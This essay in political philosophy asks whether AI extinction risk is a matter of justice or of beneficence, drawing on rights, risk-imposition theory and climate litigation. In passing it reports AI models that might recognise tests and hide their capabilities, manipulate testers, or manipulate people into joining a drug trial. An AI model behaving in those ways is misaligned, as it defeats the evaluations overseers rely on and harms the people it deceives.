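Barrett makes an exception for dystopia because its victims will exist and so can complain. But Derek Parfit's non-identity problem makes it hard to say what they can complain of.

Suppose that in 2030 a government decides against strict rules for AI. By 2110 a small group uses AI systems to control everyone else, and Lena, who is born that year, will never be able to speak freely, choose her work or leave. Her life is still worth living. If the government had chosen strict rules, the economy would have developed differently, and people would have moved to other towns and had children with other partners. Lena's parents would never have been born. So the government's decision didn't make Lena worse off, because she would not have existed without it.

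Many political philosophers answer that Lena's complaint needn't depend on comparing her life with an alternative. Barrett and Schmidt cite Simon Caney for the view that people owe it to future generations not to bring them into existence below some threshold of sufficiency, or in circumstances that will violate their rights. Bourban (2013), in *Climate Change, Potential Catastrophes and the Rights of Present and Future Generations*, uses Caney's account of human rights as a moral minimum to which people are entitled simply because they are human, and argues that severe climate change would violate future people's rights to subsistence, health and life. Lena falls below any such minimum. If she were free and comfortable, but poorer than people would have been under strict rules, she would have no complaint of this kind.

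Caspar Hare and Rahul Kumar suggest that people can owe duties to a type of person. A railway inspector owes care to tomorrow's passengers, whoever they turn out to be, and a government might owe something to the people of 2110. This would give Lena a complaint even if her life is above the minimum. But tomorrow's passengers will exist whether or not the inspector does his job, and his negligence makes them worse off. Neither is true of Lena, so the threshold is a safer basis for her claim.

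The problem also does not apply to decisions made after a person's conception. A child born in 2040 may exist only because of a careless policy in 2030, but if the government ignores a dangerous system in 2045, it leaves her at risk when she is already five years old. Each government therefore has duties to the people alive in its own time, even if governments in power before those people were conceived had none to them.

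Considerations of justice apply less easily to a future with no people. The general duty to promote justice that Barrett and Schmidt consider doesn't seem to provide a reason of justice to keep humanity going, whether it means preventing injustice or creating as much justice as possible. Extinction would perfectly fulfil a duty to prevent injustice, since a world without people contains no injustice. A duty to create as much justice as possible might require people to have as many children as they can, provided the children grow up in just societies.

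### People whose projects depend on the future

Samuel Scheffler's *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018) offers another reason, which is that people alive today have an interest in what happens after they die. A doctor might spend her career on a treatment that will take another 60 years to perfect. If humanity ends soon after her death, much of her work will have been for nothing. She exists now, so the objection about people who are never born doesn't apply to her.

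Barrett accepts that such interests matter, but not enough to explain why avoiding extinction is so important. It is also doubtful that they create a claim. The doctor can demand that others not sabotage her laboratory, but she can't demand that they make her work succeed, any more than a novelist can demand readers. If an AI catastrophe killed her, the loss of her project would add little to the loss of her life. Scheffler's point matters most if humanity dies out without anyone being killed, which is not the usual fear about AI.

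### The state's duty to protect life

A claim to protection must be a claim against someone. Kelleher's argument about health care suggests that citizens could have such a claim against their own state, and human rights law already requires states to protect life.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI. They start from the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They regard this as a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment.

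They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says the duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to dangerous activities such as running a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where a methane explosion killed 39 people in 1993. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of these activities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must do the same for AI without waiting for proof of an existential threat. Human rights law doesn't directly bind companies, so the duty falls on the states that can regulate them.

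The argument has gaps, some of which Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle requires states to act or only permits them to, and several of the cited rulings come from trade disputes in which a state wanted to regulate and had to defend its rules. The European Court also applies a stricter test when the danger is an attack on a particular person, asking whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to that person's life. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022) to show that a threat 10 to 15 years away can count, but it is a mixed precedent. The Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated Torres Strait Islanders' rights to their homes and culture by failing to protect them from rising seas, but it found no violation of their right to life, partly because there was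 still time to act.

A better precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to dangerous heatwaves. The court held that the right to private and family life includes a right to effective protection by the state from climate change's serious effects on people's lives, health and well-being, and that Switzerland had violated it. The court did not find a violation of the right to life.

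The International Court of Justice reached a similar view in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. The Court found that human rights law obliges states to take the measures necessary to protect the climate, according to *Climate change*, a European Court of Human Rights factsheet updated in 2026. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one makes it harder to argue that protecting people from a diffuse, long-term danger is generosity rather than a duty.

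In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights drew nearly the same line as Barrett, saying that states' legal obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights extend to people currently alive within their jurisdiction. The court treated future generations' inability to take part in today's decisions as an added reason for judges to check whether politicians were being short-sighted, but it did not give future people claims of their own. Even living people can find it hard to bring a claim. The court's *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases* explains that the four women who also complained as individuals did not qualify as victims, so only the association's complaint succeeded.

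### Where the analogy with climate change is weak

The biggest difference between the climate case and AI is the evidence. The court relied on harm that was already happening and on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose rigorous method it praised. The nearest equivalent for AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, records wide disagreement among experts about loss of control. A court could more easily find that a state had ignored established science on climate than on AI takeover, though AI misuse might be easier to prove than takeover.

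Climate policy also has a measurable goal. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, describes the duty to bring national emissions to net zero by mid-century as close to an obligation to achieve an outcome, whereas regional courts usually require only due diligence. There is no comparable measure of a country's contribution to AI risk, so a duty to regulate AI would have to be one of due diligence, for example to test models, inspect developers and investigate incidents. A government could fulfil that duty and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

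Jurisdiction is another obstacle. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people living in Portugal brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. The European Court held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them, because otherwise a state would have to answer to anyone abroad affected by its decisions. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has been more willing to hold states responsible for harm across borders. But most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and neither country accepts the authority of either court. Someone in Portugal endangered by an American model can demand that Portugal do what it can, but Portugal may be able to do little.

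AI fits the older law better than climate change does in one respect. The European Court said it needed a new approach to climate change because emissions come from countless ordinary activities, whereas its earlier cases involved harm from a specific source. Only a few companies, all known to their governments, are building the most capable AI systems, so regulating them is more like regulating a rubbish tip than reorganising a whole economy.

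The court also avoided telling governments what to put first. It said that even if climate change threatens humanity's existence in the long run, the conflicts involved in tackling it should be weighed through democratic decision-making, with courts checking the result. If the same approach applied to AI, a state that ignored catastrophic risk altogether would break its duty, but one that sent its only inspectors to the benefits office for a year might not.

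### Which part is justice

So people alive today can demand, as a matter of justice, that their own state take reasonable precautions until the risk is tolerable. People who will exist in the future can also demand that nobody leave them a world below a decent minimum, although they probably could not bring that claim in court. Premise 3 is therefore false about governments. It remains plausible about foreign donors, and about reducing an already tolerable risk or building refuges for the sake of people who might otherwise never live.

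The division between justice and beneficence makes it harder to argue for putting either catastrophe or bias first. Someone who appeals to the trillions of people who might live in the future is appealing to beneficence, so they can't also claim that justice strictly requires protecting those people. Someone who appeals to justice can count only people who have claims, and most of them can complain of no more than a small chance of death.

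## Does imposing a risk of catastrophe wrong people even if nothing happens?

A developer that builds a dangerous model creates the danger, whereas a government that fails to protect its citizens does not. Suppose the developer trains and releases its model, and the catastrophe it admitted was possible never happens. If it still wronged the people it endangered, premise 3 is false about developers, because they owe it to particular people not to create such risks. If it wronged nobody, a defender of the argument can say that the flagged claimants have a grievance and that everyone else was just lucky not to be harmed.

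Philosophers call a risk that never leads to harm a pure risk. In an example from Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. She hasn't hurt or frightened him, but most people would say she wronged him.

Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), explains why it is hard to deny that imposing a risk can wrong someone even if nothing happens. He describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The gun doesn't fire, and the sleeper never finds out. No amount of amusement could have justified pulling the trigger, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and a court could fairly punish it. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right, but it is hard to say which right, since the sleeper suffered no injury.

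### Is a risk itself a harm?

Exposing people to a risk may harm them even if nothing happens. In *Is risk a harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein considers cases such as a pilot who flies a full plane without enough sleep but lands safely. She argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who exposes them to one makes them worse off. Other things being equal, people prefer not to face a chance of harm, and on her view thwarting that preference harms them.

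Rowe disagrees, and his objection depends on what a probability is. If a probability is a degree of belief, it exists only in somebody's mind. He imagines Beth loading a revolver with what she thinks is a bullet but is really a blank, then aiming it at Adam. She thinks he has a one in six chance of dying, but her belief does not affect him.

If a probability is instead a feature of the world, it is still hard to find a moment at which risk alone harms someone. Suppose a lottery machine will fire a gun at Adam if ball 13 comes up. The machine will either kill him or leave him untouched, and someone looking after his interests who could predict perfectly that ball 13 would stay in the machine wouldn't pay anything to remove the risk.

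This objection is strong for AI, because a forecast of a 3% chance of extinction mostly reflects the forecaster's ignorance about how AI systems will behave. But it isn't enough to defend premise 3. Rowe accepts that Beth wrongs Adam, although he thinks the wrong is smaller if the risk is not a harm. Critics of biased AI also can't easily insist that only harm counts, because on Hellman's account an official can wrong people by demeaning them, even if they don't feel demeaned.

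The dispute matters more for repair. Many people think wrongdoers owe compensation only for harm. If they and Rowe are right, people could demand that a developer not release a dangerous model, but they couldn't demand compensation after a release that turned out to be safe.

### A right against risk, and the problem of paralysis

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), the philosopher David McCarthy proposes that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them, whether or not any harm follows. But nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. A driver might kill a cyclist, a plane might crash on a village and, as Smith points out, making toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour. If the right were absolute, nobody would be allowed to drive, fly or make toast, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

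One solution is to say that people have a right only against risks above some threshold, such as 1 in 500,000. Smith gives two objections. In the first, a man picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, and fires it at a sleeping person. The risk is 1 in 600,000, so on this view he has infringed no right, which is hard to believe.

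The second objection comes from McCarthy. Someone can dump toxic waste either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, who would each face a 1 in a million chance. If those risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is about 63%. Yet a threshold between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 would forbid the pond and allow the river.

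AI catastrophe doesn't raise the second problem, because it would strike everyone together. In the river case each person's risk is tiny even though someone will probably suffer, but with extinction each person's risk is as large as the risk to humanity. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.4% by 2100 means a 1 in 250 chance for anyone who would otherwise live that long, which is four times the risk from the pond. That estimate covers every developer over several decades, so a single release would add less. But a threshold strict enough to protect the neighbour at the pond would also cover the AI industry's combined risk.

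McCarthy keeps the right but denies that rights are absolute. Someone who suddenly needs a drug to survive may take it from a neighbour who is away, but he infringes her right to it and so must compensate her. The burden of a risk is the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10 units is as bad as a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100. The greater the burden, the more good it takes to justify imposing it. The pleasure of a country drive justifies a tiny risk to people near the road, but speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, no amount of good can justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

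Smith objects that rights become too weak if a taste for toast can override one. It is also puzzling that most people would permit a Sunday drive but not a game of Russian roulette with a million-chamber gun, even if both imposed the same risk on a neighbour for the same amount of pleasure. McCarthy suggests that the difference is one of intention, since the shooter means to put his victim at risk and the driver doesn't. Smith replies by imagining a man whose toaster is broken and who can get toast only by playing a round of low-risk roulette on someone. He wants only the toast, yet he behaves hardly any better than a man who enjoys the danger.

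Smith proposes that risk depends on what is normal as well as on what is probable. Roughly, if a toaster burns down a house, something must have gone wrong that needs explaining. If someone picks a revolver at random and gets the loaded one, nothing more needs explaining, because some draws end that way. On this view, it matters whether an AI catastrophe would be abnormal, like the fire, or normal, like drawing the loaded revolver. Developers can't reliably check what goals their training has produced, so a model could turn out to have dangerous ones without any strange accident. In that respect, the risk from AI is more like the revolver than the toaster, even if the probability is low.

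### Options and power

In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek uses autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life by choosing among adequate options, to explain what is wrong with imposing risk. He compares a risk to a trap on a path, which makes the path an unsafe choice even if nobody is caught. He admits that not every risk restricts autonomy, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city.

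The comparison suits biased AI well, because members of the flagged minority can no longer apply for benefits safely. Moreau's account also captures this loss. The comparison suits catastrophe less well, because the risk doesn't close one path and leave others open. Oberdiek could answer that a danger nobody can avoid is worse than a trap on one path, because it leaves people with no safe option. That is plausible for a large risk, but it is hard to believe that raising a person's chance of dying this year by 1 in 20,000 makes her choices any less her own.

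In *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), the philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm look instead at the relationship between those who impose a risk and those who bear it. In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family if they "wanted to be part of their beta test". Companies had moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona, where the rules were looser, and no procedure gave residents a say.

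In another of their cases, contractors didn't tell janitors that people with Covid-19 had used the offices they were sent to clean, while Amazon took great care to protect its office staff. Many of these janitors never fell ill, but they had good reason to feel that other people's lives counted for more than their own.

Maheshwari and Nyholm draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, mainly on Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree whenever they live under someone else's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so at any time and would answer to nobody. Maheshwari and Nyholm call a risk dominating when the people who impose it have power over the people who bear it, and the people who bear it can't easily escape and have no control over how the others use that power.

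A developer that risks a catastrophe fits this description. Hardly anyone can expose the developer to a comparable danger in return. A janitor can look for another job, though with some difficulty, but nobody can move away from a global catastrophe. Where no law requires anyone else's approval, the developer alone decides whether to go ahead. None of this depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the developer still wrongs people even if it never happens.

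Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the same idea to AI systems in general. They ask who makes decisions about a system, who benefits from it and who bears its risks. They think people who can't influence the decisions are in danger of being dominated by those who make them. On this account, people whom the benefits office can flag at will and people whom the developer endangers have the same kind of complaint, so the critic can't use the account to rank one group above the other.

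The domination account has limits. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that someone who throws a frisbee in a park also puts others at risk at his own discretion. They reply that the wrong is slight and the benefits of letting people play outweigh it. They also accept that Pettit's ideal is about relations among adults, so something else must explain why it is wrong to endanger a baby. The same gap applies to an AI catastrophe, which would kill children too.

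Domination can also end while the danger remains. A strict regulator might approve every training run, and the public might have every chance to object, while the risk stayed the same. Someone who then died in a catastrophe would still have had a complaint. The domination account therefore works best together with a right against risk like McCarthy's.

### When may people impose a risk?

Even if people have a right not to be put at risk, driving and flying must sometimes be permitted. Philosophers have mostly worked out when imposing a risk is permissible by considering dangers like traffic and pollution, which leave nearly everyone alive, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill everyone.

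In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers allowing people to impose risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. This would let society keep cars and trains without leaving the victims to bear their losses. The philosopher Endörfer thinks compensation also matters for contractualists, as a compromise between banning a very beneficial activity and allowing it without helping the people it injures.

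Compensation is impossible after extinction because nobody is left to receive it. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that it also fails in far smaller disasters. Damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible, so it would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster killed one million people or ten million.

Weil wants courts to make developers pay punitive damages when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been part of a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part. The damages would reflect the danger the company created as well as the harm it did. The method depends on how common such near misses are. If there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, the damages could cover a loss 1,000 times larger than the most a company could insure.

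Human extinction would be a far larger loss than a company could insure against. At the US government's value of $10 million per life, the loss of 8 billion lives would come to $80 quadrillion. If a company could insure itself for $100 billion, covering that loss would take 800,000 near misses for every extinction. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve AI systems in advance.

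A developer could instead pay everyone beforehand for bearing the risk. At $1,000 each for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, paying the whole world would cost $8 trillion. Someone who refused the money would still bear the risk. So compensation can't justify imposing a risk on everyone.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks people may expose someone to a risk only if doing so is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them gets to use the roads, and even people who never drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. People can apply this test before anything happens, so it doesn't depend on a catastrophe leaving survivors.

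Hansson's test is hard for AI developers to pass because it requires an advantage for each person exposed to the risk, not just a large total benefit. Most people impose no comparable risk on the developers, so the advantage to them would have to come in other ways. A 60-year-old woman with heart disease could reasonably accept a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe if AI research cut her chance of dying from the disease by five percentage points. But a healthy ten-year-old has less to gain soon and more years to lose, and a garment worker in Bangladesh may never be able to afford the new medicines.

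Contractualists ask whether the developer could justify its conduct to each person it endangers. Rahul Kumar, whose view Maheshwari and Nyholm describe, thinks a drunk driver wrongs pedestrians because they are entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits. The test also applies to a catastrophe that would leave no survivors, since people have the complaint before it happens. But the result depends on how contractualists measure complaints.

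If they measure complaints by the risk people face beforehand (ex ante), a dying patient whom AI might cure could have a stronger objection to stopping than anyone has to continuing, much as Donald had a stronger claim than the people living under the volcano. If they measure complaints by what people suffer in the outcome (ex post), a catastrophe would give everyone the strongest complaint possible. On either view, a developer can't justify itself to anyone without some account of how large the risk is.

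### The taxi and the rising bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the leading AI companies are acting impermissibly. He imagines sitting in a taxi with two close family members when a bridge ahead starts to rise. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. He compares this to the decision Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then faced over releasing GPT-5, which the company released that year.

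Häggström notes three differences between the taxi driver and Altman. The passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. The stakes are also much higher for Altman, because GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes but might also kill eight billion people. And unlike Altman, the taxi driver asks permission. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

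The second difference is less clear than he suggests, because a larger benefit is usually a reason to accept more risk. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will compare it to a taxi taking a bleeding passenger to hospital. In that case jumping the bridge is at least worth discussing, but the driver would still have to ask the other passengers.

Häggström finds one earlier case of people risking everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied this and judged it very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, called for further research, and released the model. Nothing terrible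 happened in either case, but the people at risk had no say in whether to rely on these judgements.

He answers the problem of paralysis by allowing some risk. He would accept a taxi manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. He says crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. A model with a one in a million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average. He thinks this should weigh heavily but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

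Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept in return for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that other things threaten humanity too and that AI might save it from some of them. Häggström does not give a figure for his own parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he estimates at well over 10%. That estimate is higher than most of the survey medians.

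He says developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he thinks their tests can't show this. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, though this is also true of cars and medicines. His other objections are more specific to AI. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Staff also have to run a model to test it, so if it is dangerously good at manipulating people, they are exposed before they find out.

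### How the risk adds up

Aaronson's 2% was meant for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 as well, and for every new model from OpenAI's rivals. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ:

| Releases | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
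| 10 | 82% |
| 35 | 49% |
| 100 | 13% |

If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk across all 35 at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks are not independent. If one model proves harmless, a slightly improved version probably will too, so the total risk from 35 releases of similar models would be lower than the table shows. But later models are more capable, and the danger may grow with each generation. The argument doesn't need precise numbers, because a limit on total risk can't allow every company to use up the whole limit with each release.

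### Whose permission?

A doctor needs each patient's informed consent, and each passenger in the taxi can refuse. Brian Green, in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (2023), points out that the bystanders a self-driving car might hit, unlike its buyer, sign no papers. The risk of AI catastrophe puts everyone in the position of those bystanders.

Häggström doubts that individual consent can work on this scale. If each of eight billion people had a veto, a single objector could block any project that affects many people, and nobody could have built the railways or the power grid. If a majority could overrule the objectors, the result wouldn't be informed consent. He quotes Hansson's point that anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

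But he still thinks the companies need the population's collective consent, given democratically. Even if the companies' plans succeed, they will disrupt the labour market and transform society, and he thinks doing this without clear democratic consent is, on the face of it, an injustice to everyone. Consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in 2025 he saw no such elections. Green suggests that elected representatives could decide on the public's behalf, as they do in foreign policy.

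Democratic consent is weaker than a passenger's permission. American voters can't consent for someone in Portugal, and children can't vote. A majority also has no general right to gamble with a minority's lives, though here the majority would at least run the same risk as everyone else. A vote would give people some control over the danger, which would address much of Maheshwari and Nyholm's concern. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow AI development, but if informed voters decided that faster medical progress was worth the risk, critics of the developers would have a much weaker case.

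### The developers' replies

The leaders of these companies can't claim they didn't know about the risk. In 2023 interviews, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25%. Häggström thinks they carry on partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they trust their own staff to manage the danger. He stresses that this explains their behaviour but doesn't excuse it. However, some of the reasons developers give would be good excuses if they were true.

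Developers can argue that the technology will do enough good to justify the risk. On McCarthy's sliding scale, this argument could succeed if the risk is small. But he allows that some burdens may be too great for any benefit to justify, and a 10% chance of death is a plausible example, since it is not much better than Russian roulette. Developers also have to consider safer ways of getting the same benefits. If slower development would produce the same medicines five years later at a much lower risk, the only benefit of hurrying is having them five years sooner. That could still be a great benefit, because people will die during those years, but it is much smaller than the total benefit of the medicines.

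A careful company may also say that it makes everyone safer by taking part in AI development. Suppose its rivals alone would create a 5% risk of catastrophe, but the total would be 4% with the careful company in the lead. Its work then reduces everyone's risk, and it is hard to see who could complain.

However, the company may be wrong about its effect on the race. According to Häggström, DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. If each new competitor makes the others hurry, the total risk might be 6% instead of 4%. The company is also judging its own case, like a taxi driver who jumps the bridge because he thinks the next driver would do it worse. Its defence would be more convincing if outsiders could check its claims and it had committed to stopping when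 the danger became too great.

Anthropic weakened a commitment of this kind in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense if the company's participation reduces the risk. But it also means the company gives up a safeguard when the race is closest, which is when people most need it.

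Developers can also point out that governments permit their work. A government's decision to license a dangerous activity carries some weight, especially if the people affected could object. But a government that hasn't forbidden something hasn't agreed to it on the public's behalf. The tests in Chandler were legal too. The accord that leading American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, according to MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), so the companies keep most of their discretion. And no government can agree to a risk on behalf of people in other countries.

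Each company might add that its own contribution to the risk is small. One driver can reasonably say this about climate change, but one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems cannot. If ten companies contributed equally to a 3% risk of extinction, each would expose everyone alive to a risk of about 1 in 330, three times the risk that the man with the toxic waste would impose on his neighbour at the pond.

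A better version of this reply is that if one company stopped, another would take its place. Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". If the replacement were immediate and just as dangerous, stopping would protect nobody. But a member of a firing squad wrongs the victim even if the other bullets would have killed him anyway. Häggström compares the companies to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for himself and all end up worse off. People usually escape such situations through an agreement that someone can enforce, so a company that makes this defense should ask for one.

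### What the developers conceded in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

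This is a bigger concession than the 2023 statement on extinction. Someone can sign a general warning and still think his own company's work is safe enough, but it is much harder to call for the whole industry to slow down while claiming that it already keeps the risk acceptable. By inviting outside evaluators, Amodei and Altman also accepted that the public shouldn't have to rely on the companies' own tests. OpenAI's pause in training suggests that stopping is feasible for a leading company, at least briefly.

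The companies don't all agree on slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had delayed one of his own company's models but implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The companies that want to slow down can therefore still say that a rival would carry on without them.

Amodei's proposals would probably reduce the risk, but the first two would give the public little control over it. An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but unless the law requires otherwise, the company still decides what to do about it. If companies agree among themselves how fast to develop AI, the people they endanger still depend on the companies' goodwill.

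Premise 3 is therefore false of a developer that imposes a serious risk on everyone and can't justify it to them. That developer is already wronging people, and like the benefits office with its claimants, it owes them the first step of repair, which is to stop. That means holding back the dangerous work until it can show that imposing the risk is permissible. If no catastrophe happens, there will be no decisions to reverse and perhaps no losses to compensate, so almost everything the developer owes these people is due before anyone knows whether they will come to harm.

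## How can a certain injustice be weighed against an unlikely catastrophe?

Suppose the government that is short of inspectors can pay for only one of two programmes, which cost the same. Programme A is certain to prevent 5,000 wrongful accusations of benefit fraud. Programme B lowers by one in a million the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people now alive. To compare them, suppose a wrongful accusation is one-twentieth as bad as a death. Then A prevents harm equal to 250 deaths, and B prevents 8,000 expected deaths (8 billion × one in a million).

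These numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody knows how much a given programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the harm from an accusation varies, since an office may withdraw one within a week while another causes a family to lose its home. But people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about which programme to choose.

### Expected harm

The simplest rule is to prevent as much expected harm as possible. By this rule, B is 32 times better than A, and the two would tie only if B lowered the risk by about one in 32 million. Giving the accusations more weight doesn't easily change the result, because each would have to be worse than 1.6 deaths for A to be the better choice.

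The size of programme A matters more. If it prevented 160,000 accusations, it would do as much as B. Robodebt raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, which equals 21,650 deaths if each debt counts as one-twentieth of a death. Many of those debts were small, so the figure is probably too high. But a programme that could reliably stop a scandal of that size might compete with B even on a rule that gives justice no special weight.

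All this counts only people alive now. If the catastrophe ended humanity, it would also prevent future lives, and the estimate of 100 trillion expected future people changes the comparison completely:

| People counted | Expected lives B protects | B compared with A | Risk reduction at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive now | 8,000 | 32 to 1 | 1 in 32 million |
| Also 100 trillion future people | about 100 million | about 400,000 to 1 | 1 in 400 billion |

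*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) suggests that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, B should cost about $100 million. A government that could prevent wrongful accusations for less than $625 each could stop more than 160,000 for the same money, so choosing A would do more for people alive today.

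Greaves and MacAskill also work out what a sceptic would have to believe. If the risk of catastrophe is only 0.001%, and $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk, the spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion. If B achieved only this, it would prevent 0.8 expected deaths among people alive now, about 1/300 of what A achieves, but it would also protect 10,000 expected future lives, 40 times what A achieves. They think such pessimism is unreasonable, though they accept that the numbers are contentious. For a sceptic who holds these beliefs, the choice between A and B depends entirely on whether future people count, and the reason to count people who might never exist is one of beneficence.

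### Extra weight for justice

On the weak reading of premise 4, justice has extra weight but not absolute priority. Suppose that preventing an injustice counts w times as much as preventing an equally harmful misfortune that wrongs nobody. A then scores 250 × w. If the catastrophe would be such a misfortune, B still scores 8,000, so A scores higher only if w is more than 32. Stopping one wrongful accusation would then have to matter more than saving one and a half people from a flood. Ross's example of a promise, in which justice takes precedence when the amounts of good are nearly equal, doesn't support a weight that large. If future generations are included, w would have to exceed about 400,000 for A to score higher.

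The extra weight applies to both programmes if the catastrophe would also be an injustice. If all 8 billion victims would be wronged, the comparison is between 250 × w and 8,000 × w, so the weight cancels and B is 32 times better again. In between, let s be the share of B's expected deaths that would be injustices. A comes out ahead when:

250 × w > 8,000 × (1 − s + s × w)

| Share of expected deaths that would be injustices | Weight A needs |
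|---|---|
| None | more than 32 |
| 1% | more than 47 |
| 2% | more than 87 |
| 3% | more than 776 |
| 1 in 32 (3.125%) or more | no weight is enough |

This rule therefore supports the critic only if the critic is about 97% sure that the catastrophe would wrong nobody alive today. That confidence is hard to defend if people can demand reasonable precautions from their governments and if developers wrong the people they recklessly endanger.

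The critic might say that being wronged is bad in itself, whatever the size of the harm, and so add a fixed amount of badness for each victim. This helps the critic's case a little, because it treats a false accusation and a killing as equally great wrongs. But if the catastrophe would be an injustice, B prevents 8,000 expected wrongs and A prevents only 5,000, and the people B protects would also lose much more.

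### Absolute priority

On the strong reading of premise 4, no amount of any other good can outweigh an injustice. If the catastrophe would wrong nobody, the government must choose A, even if A prevented only a single accusation and B removed a 50% chance of catastrophe. Some defenders might accept this, but they have more trouble when nobody is sure whether an action prevents an injustice.

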